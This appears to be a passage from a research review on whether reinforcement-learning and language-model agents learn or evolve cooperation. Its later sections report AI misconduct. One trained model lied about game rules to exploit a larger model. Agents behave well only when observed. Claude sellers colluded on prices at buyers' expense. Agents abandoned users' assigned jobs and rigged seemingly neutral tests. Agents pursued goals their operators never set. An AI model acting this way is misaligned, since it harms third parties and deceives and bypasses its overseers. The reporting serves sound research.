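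The learners also had to give future rewards a lot of weight. Cooperation almost disappeared when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower. In a two-player game with these payoffs, tit for tat can resist defectors as long as w is above 0.09. The comparison is imperfect because these agents had several neighbours at once, but it suggests that agents must give future rewards much more weight to discover cooperation by trial and error than to sustain it.

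Among reinforcement learning agents on networks where some had many more links than others, cooperation peaked at four neighbours and the best-connected agents almost always defected. When agents imitate successful neighbours instead, well-connected agents usually cooperate and help others to do so. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that supports cooperation among imitating agents will also support it among agents trained by reinforcement learning.

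### Allowing for each other's learning

An ordinary learner treats the other players as part of a fixed environment, although they are learning too. In the game where giving someone 15 dollars costs the giver 5, an agent that always refuses teaches its partner to refuse, because the partner gets nothing for giving. An agent that gives only after its partner has given teaches the partner to give. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering this, because refusing saves it 5 dollars now and the effect on its partner's learning comes later.

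In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to increase

payoff (own strategy, partner's strategy)

while a LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

payoff (own strategy, partner's strategy + partner's next learning step)

The learner's strategy affects what its partner learns next, so the calculation includes that effect. Two LOLA learners can arrive at tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists the method's drawbacks: it requires knowledge of how the partner learns, its calculations are very sensitive to chance, and it accounts only for the immediate effect on the partner.

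In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems by giving agents a longer memory. The agents play many games in a row with the same partner, observe how its behaviour changes between games, and learn from the total reward over the series. They don't need access to the partner's learning rule.

Against ordinary learners, these agents became extortioners much like Press and Dyson's, and the learners found by trial and error that they still did better by cooperating. But when two of these agents played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

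Agents that trained with both ordinary learners and agents of their own kind learned to cooperate with their own kind. Training with ordinary learners gave them a reason to stop defecting, and training with agents like themselves gave them a reason to stop extorting. Agents that trained only with their own kind ended up defecting, because they never saw a partner visibly learn from their behaviour.

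Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-player version of Cleanup, where players can also briefly freeze each other. Agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, they exploited them by leaving them more of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did with the other types of agent tested.

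Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got similar results from a simpler method in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents remembered only the current game of 100 rounds. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which. To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

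This ability to adapt also made the agents vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two extortioners trained together moved towards cooperation. In the full experiment, all of this happened in a single training process, and the agents learned to cooperate. They ended up defecting if they knew from the start whom they were playing, or if the researchers removed the fixed strategies.

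This is good evidence for training with varied partners, although the fixed strategies were simple and responded only to the previous round. It also shows that this kind of cooperation depends on the partner's ability to retaliate, since nothing in the training discourages the agents from exploiting a partner that can't.

### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with what they have learned from human writing and from training as helpful assistants. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this background protects them from learning to defect. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself and each player rewarded only for its own payoff.

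In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's average payoff started above that of mutual defection and then fell to it. Two bargaining games ended the same way. The researchers had called the moves A and B and left out the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma so that models couldn't simply rely on descriptions of it in their training data.

In one of these, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. One player values each coin at 10 and the other at 1, and the roles vary. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the winning hand marks the player who values the coins more. The players exchange messages before claiming coins. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50 a round. If both claim everything, the game splits the coins equally and each averages 27.5. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands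 but still claimed all the coins.

Rewarding each model for the total of both players' payoffs solved this problem. Models trained this way earned almost the maximum when they played with each other, but did very badly against greedy models.

To get models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment. LOLA would have been impractical, because ten times as many parameters would require about a hundred times as much computation. Advantage Alignment changes only the score that tells the model whether to repeat an action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's usual result in the same situation. The new score is

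own advantage + weight × own recent advantages × partner's advantage

Suppose a generous action lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and the weight is 0.5. If the player's recent advantages add up to 2, the score is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training makes generosity more likely. If they add up to −2, the score is −1 − 3 = −4, so training makes it less likely. The player learns to be generous when it has recently done well and to hold back when it hasn't, much like tit for tat. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players, which adds up the effects on all the other players.

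The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split:

| What training rewards | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy model | The greedy model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for much better protection against greedy models.

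A harder test is whether a new model can learn to exploit a trained one. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they set to reason only briefly. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. When the opponent was a frozen Advantage Alignment model, the new model found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

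The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced garbled text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which competing developers might not share. The trained models also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to such a partner's 103 in the other bargaining game.

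Training against earlier versions of the same model helped in that game. Without them, average payoffs fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy models get. But when the researchers kept the earlier versions and removed the part of the score that includes the partner's advantage, every run became greedy. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from varied opponents alone, perhaps because random strategies differ from each other much more than earlier versions of one model do.

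### Rewarding moral behaviour directly

Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game, so their results don't show whether cooperation carries over from one game to another. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on moral principles. Some rewards were utilitarian and depended on the consequences for both players, while others were deontological and depended on whether the model followed a rule.

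With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two players together get 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. A model rewarded for the total therefore gets 2 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. A model that had learned a selfish strategy unlearned it when trained with moral rewards. Some moral strategies also carried over to several other games of the same type.

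This is encouraging, but *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. All of them were simple games with a payoff table, so a model could do well by applying what it had learned about such tables without becoming more cooperative in a negotiation or a shared project.

A model that always cooperates is also easy to exploit, as were the models that Piche and colleagues rewarded for the total payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that other studies have also found that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but sometimes make models more vulnerable to selfish agents. A rule that allows retaliation would reduce this risk.

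Developers could reward a model's reasons as well as its moves. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) replaces the reward for moral actions with a score for moral reasoning, which another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigns from 0 to 4. The score depends partly on whether the reasoning supports the action. This could help distinguish a model that cooperates on principle from one that has only learned which move is rewarded. But the researchers didn't check the scores against human moral judgements, and a model could learn to write whatever reasoning scores highly.

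## Do populations of language-model agents evolve toward cooperation?

Selection can change how language-model agents behave even if nobody retrains the models, because an agent's behaviour also depends on text that can be copied, rewritten or dropped, such as its instructions or a strategy it has drawn up. Experiments that apply selection to this text are much cheaper than training, but their results conflict. Populations that play in pairs mostly end up cooperating, while those that play in large groups end up selfish.

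### Advice from the survivors

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether agents would develop cooperation based on reputation. Each population consisted of 12 copies of one model.

1. Each agent writes a strategy and starts with 10 units of a resource.
2. In each round the agents form pairs. One agent, the donor, gives up as much as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving.
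3. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor. It also sees what that earlier recipient had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back.
4. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own versions.
5. The new population plays again, for ten generations in all.

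The agents know that the best half will survive, but not how many rounds they will play. Vallinder and Hughes meant to rule out direct reciprocity by never pairing the same two agents twice. Over 12 rounds, however, some pairs must repeat, because the agents take turns at giving and each has only six possible partners. Donors still have little chance to repay anyone directly, because they get no record of their own past dealings with a recipient.

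Small differences in generosity add up quickly in this game. If everyone always gives away the same share, the average agent ends with:

| Share given away | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

An agent that gives nothing still ends up richer than its neighbours, unless they notice and give it less.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. Only populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average over the generations. In each model's best run, the share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation started by giving 20%, while one from the tenth started at 6%. Claude's strategies became more generous and much more complicated. One of them started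 at 62%, then matched a weighted average of the last three donations in the chain and gave less to recipients who had been stingy.

Cooperation among Claude agents failed in two of the five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes call it reliable. In the first generation, agents in those two runs gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs that succeeded. This would fit a threshold like the one in the Stag Hunt, but five runs are too few to establish it.

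When donors saw only the recipient's last donation instead of a chain of past donations, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's small gains disappeared. This fits the theory of reputation, in which an observer who sees someone refuse to help needs to know whether the person refused was a defector.

In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option made Claude's populations richer and Gemini's poorer, and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%. Claude agents punished so rarely that their gain must have come from the threat of punishment, the mere mention of it in the prompt, or chance differences between runs.

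### Selection or rewriting?

Claude's donations may have risen because generous agents survived more often, or because Claude tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes found some evidence for both. More generous agents had the advantage in six generations of Claude's best run and only two of GPT-4o's. Claude's newcomers were also often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

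Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to separate these effects. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In one market, agents paid fines for wrong answers, and in another they paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude created its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third condition, without money, two random agents left each round, and rewritten copies of other random agents replaced them.

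| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but selection may not account for all of that, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the third condition, which had no selection. The 29-point rise apparently happened because Claude's rewritten instructions tended to ask for more careful work, though with ten runs per condition it could be due to chance. The first market ended up significantly more accurate than the populations without selection, but it didn't use significantly more tokens.

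In the second market, selection clearly overcame any such tendency. Instructions such as "Do not write a single word" spread because they saved tokens, and accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, and the agents couldn't have planned this because they didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback.

The equivalent check for the donor game would be to pick the six survivors at random. If donations still rose, the increase would come from how Claude rewrites advice, and selection might contribute little. Other models, or even a differently worded request for a new strategy, might then lower donations.

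### Written strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

A second series of experiments avoids this problem because nobody rewrites the strategies once selection begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models that choose one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them, and a written strategy lets people check what an agent will do before they use it.

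Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into computer programs. The researchers repeated this with three styles of request:

- a plain description of the game
- the same description, after which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy
- a story with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, that avoided the language of game theory

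Populations of 12 players then went through the Moran process described earlier. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy with that attitude for each match of 1,000 rounds. A player's fitness was its total payoff against all the others, and the process continued until only one attitude remained.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often aggressive players took over. Each range gives the lowest and highest results across models and styles of request. "Mistakes" means each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

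| | 4 of 12 aggressive at first | The same, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at first | The same, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Two models from 2024 | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Four newer Western models | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| Four Chinese models | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

When the three attitudes started equally common and the agents made no mistakes, aggression did worse than chance in all 30 combinations of model and request.

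The theory would predict this for such long matches, because most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit for tat, whose first-round loss to a defector hardly matters over 1,000 rounds. The experiments therefore show mainly that language models write good strategies that reciprocate. Their neutral strategies also cooperated almost all the time, so the models seem to lean towards cooperation in this game unless someone asks for aggression.

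The payoffs explain why the outcome sometimes depends on the starting population. With plain requests, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against the aggressive ones. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, an aggressive player and a cooperative one would both average 1.94. Aggressive players took over in 66% of cases, almost exactly their initial share. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, an aggressive player would average only 1.51 and a cooperative one 1.84, and aggressive players took over in 36% of cases.

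Mistakes helped aggressive players in most cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make it harder to tell an attempt at exploitation from an accident. Mistakes also damage cooperation directly, as between two tit for tat players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round against each other without mistakes and 2.07 with them. The cooperative strategies that Claude had written for a story instead of a game did better with mistakes, earning 2.51.

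Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its work also helped the aggressive strategies. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.57 against cooperative ones, up from 2.09. They did better by cooperating more, so when "aggressive" players took over in these runs, the result was less hostile than that label suggests.

Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative players were the most common winners in 10 of 12 combinations of Western model and request. For the Chinese models it was 6 of 12, and neutral players won most often in the rest. Neutral and cooperative strategies behave almost identically when they meet, so which of them wins is largely chance, and the lower count doesn't show that Chinese models are less cooperative. When a different model translated about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the count rose from 6 to 9.

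How often aggression wins is more informative. With plain requests, an even start and no mistakes, aggression won an average of 5% of the time for both the Western and the Chinese models. The differences within each group were larger. The Chinese models ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the Western models ranged from 2% to 14%. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that comparing individual labs makes more sense than comparing countries. But the two Google models were among the furthest apart, so even a lab may be too broad a category.

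### From pairs to large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs to groups, and cooperation did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote more than 9,000 strategies for three games, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the collective.

- In the public good game, players can contribute to a pool that doubles in value and is then shared equally.
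- In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. Further contributions are wasted.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much.

The researchers simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant based on one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. The assistants played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well, and at most 73% if the other user had done better. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

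| | Public good | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is measured from 0%, the worst total payoff possible in a game, to 100%, the best. The exact figures depended on how strongly users favoured successful peers, but larger groups had a greater risk of bad outcomes at every strength tested.

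Part of the explanation is that a player loses more by contributing in a larger group. In the public good game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 2 divided by the size of the group, for a net loss of 0.50 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64.

Retaliation is also much less effective in a large group. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not which ones. A player who stops contributing because of one defector therefore punishes everyone, and in a group of 64 this has little effect on the defector. In a group of four, one player's decision can determine whether the others keep contributing.

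Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users choose a collective assistant, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of such assistants and do very well, but a group of 64 almost never will. However, as the earlier public good example showed, random grouping alone doesn't favour people who contribute at a loss. The advantage probably depends on strategies that keep contributing as long as enough others do, since these do especially well together.

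Selfish assistants could also exploit the collective ones in the collective risk game. Once the collective assistants were in the majority, too many of them contributed, so a selfish assistant could keep its own contribution without putting the benefit at risk.

The instruction only roughly predicted behaviour. In the common resource game with groups of four, 44% of users ended up with selfish assistants, but welfare still reached 91%. Nearly all of those assistants were Gemini's, and its selfish strategies did well there. In groups of 64, Gemini's collective strategies achieved only about half the possible welfare, even when every member used them.

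### Changing the chance of another round

In a repeated game, selection should also favour defection when players are unlikely to meet again. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) by varying the chance that a match would end after each round. Each population had 24 players, with two copies of each of ten simple strategies, such as tit for tat, and two copies of each of two language models. The models chose every move themselves and gave a reason for it. The process ran for five phases, and players multiplied in proportion to the square of their relative score, which made selection strong.

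| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini players at the end | GPT players at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 75% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Tit for tat is secure with these payoffs if the chance of another round is at least 2/3, so defection should win only in the last row, and it did. In that row, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew to two-thirds of the population. The other eight players used a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end, but GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out by the third phase.

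In another tournament, where each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, those two models played against Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time, but the number of GPT players still fell from four to three, while the number of Gemini players rose to six and Claude players to five.

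Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old. The gap in the last row is too wide for chance in a few matches to explain, but chance could easily explain the smaller changes in population.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation advantageous. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

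When the models played only once, all the recent ones defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its games. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points, so defecting was the right answer. The result shows that the recent models follow such an instruction even when everyone ends up worse off, but we can't tell from it how they would play without one.

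Each of the following changes can in theory make cooperation the best choice for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round and see what their new partner did recently. In a second version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. A player who uses this mediator gets 2 if the other does too, and 1 if the other defects, which is never worse than defecting.
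- **Contracts.** Players can agree to payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. The defector then gets 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers applied the replicator dynamics to the shares of the six models.

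| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection reduced cooperation in the single game by removing GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed models that handled the new rules badly. GPT-4o again did worst, partly because it sometimes picked its move at random, to "stay unpredictable", even after working out which move was best. The same kind of selection can therefore reduce cooperation or bring it close to 100%, depending on the rules of the game.

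Reputation did badly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. They also did slightly worse with more information about earlier partners, whereas Claude had benefited from such information in the donor game, possibly because the agents there inherited advice from survivors, which could help them develop a shared way to judge each other. Tewolde, one of the *CoopEval* researchers, makes a similar point in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, where he says the models in *CoopEval* had no way to agree on what a record meant. He also stresses that these results apply to particular versions of each mechanism, and that a better reputation system might change the ranking.

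Contracts worked best, but they need someone to enforce them and something players can transfer to each other. Repetition needs neither, which makes its score of 0.99 after selection more impressive.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Some researchers have found that models trained to reason step by step cooperate less than others. Li and Shirado reported this for several social dilemmas in 2025, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free riders in repeated public goods games. This would be worrying, because developers train models to reason in order to make them more capable.

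*CoopEval* suggests that reasoning only partly explains the defection. Models without it also defected in single games, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

The two versions of Gemini also had similar payoffs in most other conditions. When all models were equally common, the version with reasoning scored 0.63 under repetition and 0.87 under mediation, while the version without it scored 0.65 and 0.85. Payoffs are only an indirect measure of cooperation, but a large effect of reasoning would probably have shown up in them.

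Reasoning seems to help a model find the choice that gives it the higher payoff, so its effect depends on the game. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, that choice is defection. When the game was repeated or a contract was in place, most of the models' explanations for their choices still referred to their own payoff, which now gave them a reason to cooperate. Aggressive strategies for the repeated game also became more cooperative when models criticised and rewrote them.

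### Why the results conflict

The results conflict most between pairs of agents, which cooperated, and large groups, which didn't. The experiments also differed in other ways, including game length, population size and the rule for copying. But in the study of hundreds of agents, only group size changed between the two sets of results, so it must be at least part of the cause. A larger population needn't be a problem if agents still interact in pairs and can recognise a defector, though developers can't count on that protection when they want many agents to share a resource.

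Differences between models are harder to interpret because the rankings change between experiments, and the same model can look cooperative in one game and selfish in another. In the donor game, the OpenAI model was the least cooperative of the three, but in Zúñiga Bolívar's Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini looked like the most cooperative of the four Western models. Its cooperative strategies won 70% of the time after rewriting. Yet in groups of 64, selfish assistants based on that model took over 65% of the population in the public good game and 80% in the collective risk game.

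Even details that shouldn't matter can change how often models cooperate. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which they tried to keep their penalties low. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged, just as switching from dollars to cents would. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. The effect also varied with the language of the prompt, though the Chinese and Arabic versions contained contradictory instructions about whether to seek high or low numbers.

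Telling a model to be selfish or cooperative sometimes had the opposite effect. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more at every scale when the prompt called them selfish, and all five models did so when the penalties were very small. Han and colleagues didn't select among the models, but if an experiment did and selection favoured agents with a "selfish" prompt, researchers would need to check how those agents behaved.

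Another concern is that a model may cooperate because it is repeating the recommended answer from its training data, which includes many books and articles about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat. When Willis and colleagues disguised the game as a trade negotiation, both models still seemed to recognise it and wrote the usual kinds of strategy. In *CoopEval*, models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues think this might be because the game is so common in training data.

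Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization can't explain their results, because the models faced unfamiliar opponents and didn't know when a match would end. Gemini's explanations often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. But textbooks already teach that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again, so Gemini could have applied that theory without working it out. The theory was presumably in GPT-4o mini's training data too.

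An agent that recognises a business deal as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and responds sensibly is doing what its users would want, so recognising a game isn't necessarily a flaw. But success in a famous game may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. A model that fully understood the incentives would play the same way whether the payoffs were in dollars or cents, and several of the models that Han and colleagues tested did not.

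Most of these experiments also allow only limited evolution. In the Prisoner's Dilemma populations, the large groups and *CoopEval*, selection can make one strategy or model more common than another, but it can't produce new ones. Agents wrote new strategies for cooperation from one generation to the next only in the donor game. Claude's success there is therefore the best evidence that language models can evolve cooperation through their prompts, but only three of the five runs succeeded, and there was no comparison in which the survivors were chosen at random.

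## Would cooperation selected among AI systems extend to people?

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents' partners were other programs. People who propose selecting for cooperation want models that also treat humans well, and cooperation among programs doesn't guarantee that. Critics have raised four main objections, which concern deception, loyalty to one's own group, unequal power and the origins of human kindness.

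### Selecting for the appearance of cooperation

Selection acts only on what affects a score, so it can favour agents that merely look cooperative. Commenters on ozb's forum proposal expected an arms race between deception and detection, while ozb thought genuine altruism would still do well because it is hard to fake.

Whether ozb is right depends partly on how much an agent loses by pretending. Suppose an agent loses 5 points each time it helps. A pretender helps only when someone is watching, and loses 1 point per encounter by checking. If 10% of encounters go unwatched, the pretender saves an average of 0.5 points per encounter by not helping, which is less than it loses by checking, so honest cooperators do better. If 40% go unwatched, it saves 2 points and does better than they do. Developers can watch almost everything in a training run, so selection there may favour agents that help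 without checking.

But language models already know a lot about how tests differ from ordinary use, so checking whether they are being tested may take them almost no effort. Developers who watch an agent constantly also never find out what it does when unobserved. One commenter had a similar worry that agents that learned to cooperate in ozb's world, where cooperation is well rewarded and resources are plentiful, might behave differently where neither is true.

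As in the flattery example, deceptive behaviour can spread even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies simulated populations of models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test). A deceptive belief does harm but tests well. Models with a better average signal leave more copies.

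In the simplest version, value and signal both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them measures how good the test is. The share of all beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(correlation)/2π

With a correlation of 0.8, about 10% of all beliefs test well but are harmful. Since half of all beliefs test well, about one in five of those is harmful. With a correlation of 0.5, it is one in three. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% however strongly selection favoured high scorers, and stronger selection mostly got the population there sooner.

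Eicher then sorted beliefs into three clusters. One was good and tested well, one was harmful and tested equally well, and one was nearly neutral and tested poorly. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the harmful cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection probably explains only part of that rise. Because the good and harmful clusters test equally well, selection can only remove neutral beliefs. If the other 90% were half good and half neutral, removing all the neutral ones would raise the harmful share from 10% to 18%. The final count also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that happen to do slight harm and test fairly well, and some of those would have been there from the start.

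Deception fell significantly, with no loss of test performance, only when Eicher combined three changes: evaluators got better at judging true value, new test questions replaced those that had stopped being informative, and mutation kept supplying new beliefs. Mutation presumably matters because selection can't replace a harmful belief if no model holds a better one.

This suggests that developers can stay ahead of deception if they keep improving their tests, which is the best reply to the objection. However, the simulation assumes that evaluators improve without explaining how they could. Its models also can't study the evaluators, whereas a capable language model might.

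### Cooperation at other people's expense

Even sincere cooperation can harm those outside the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight Claude agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

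Suppose four sellers buy an item for 10, and 100 buyers each want one and go to the cheapest seller. If every seller charges 15, each serves 25 buyers and earns 125 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 gets all the buyers and earns 499 that round, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10. Given that threat, keeping the price at 15 is better if the chance of another round is at least about 75%. The threat of retaliation sustains cooperation among the sellers, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The buyers, who have no move in the game, together pay 500 more each round than they would if the items sold at cost.

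Nobody had selected these agents for cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show that such selection would make collusion more common. But the models began colluding without help, and a developer who copied the most profitable community would select for collusion unless the score included the buyers' losses. If it did, the sellers' gain of 500 in the example would cancel the buyers' loss of 500, and the total would fall if the higher price stopped some people from buying.

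Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how agents can settle a dispute without consulting the people they work for. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them. This was much better than fighting, and no outcome could have satisfied all three instructions. Still, the agents chose the method themselves, and one looked for tests that would seem neutral while favouring its own language.

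Researchers at METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 helped one another pursue goals their operators hadn't set, and that some gave up their own runs to do so (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Do models favour their own kind?

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether models act as if they care about each other's welfare. They put five models in seven settings. In one, an agent's jobs fill a shared queue for computing time, and a second agent can't get anything done unless the first gives up some of its places. In another, an agent manages a subagent that receives abusive comments on its work, and the researchers check whether the manager comforts it or reports the abuse.

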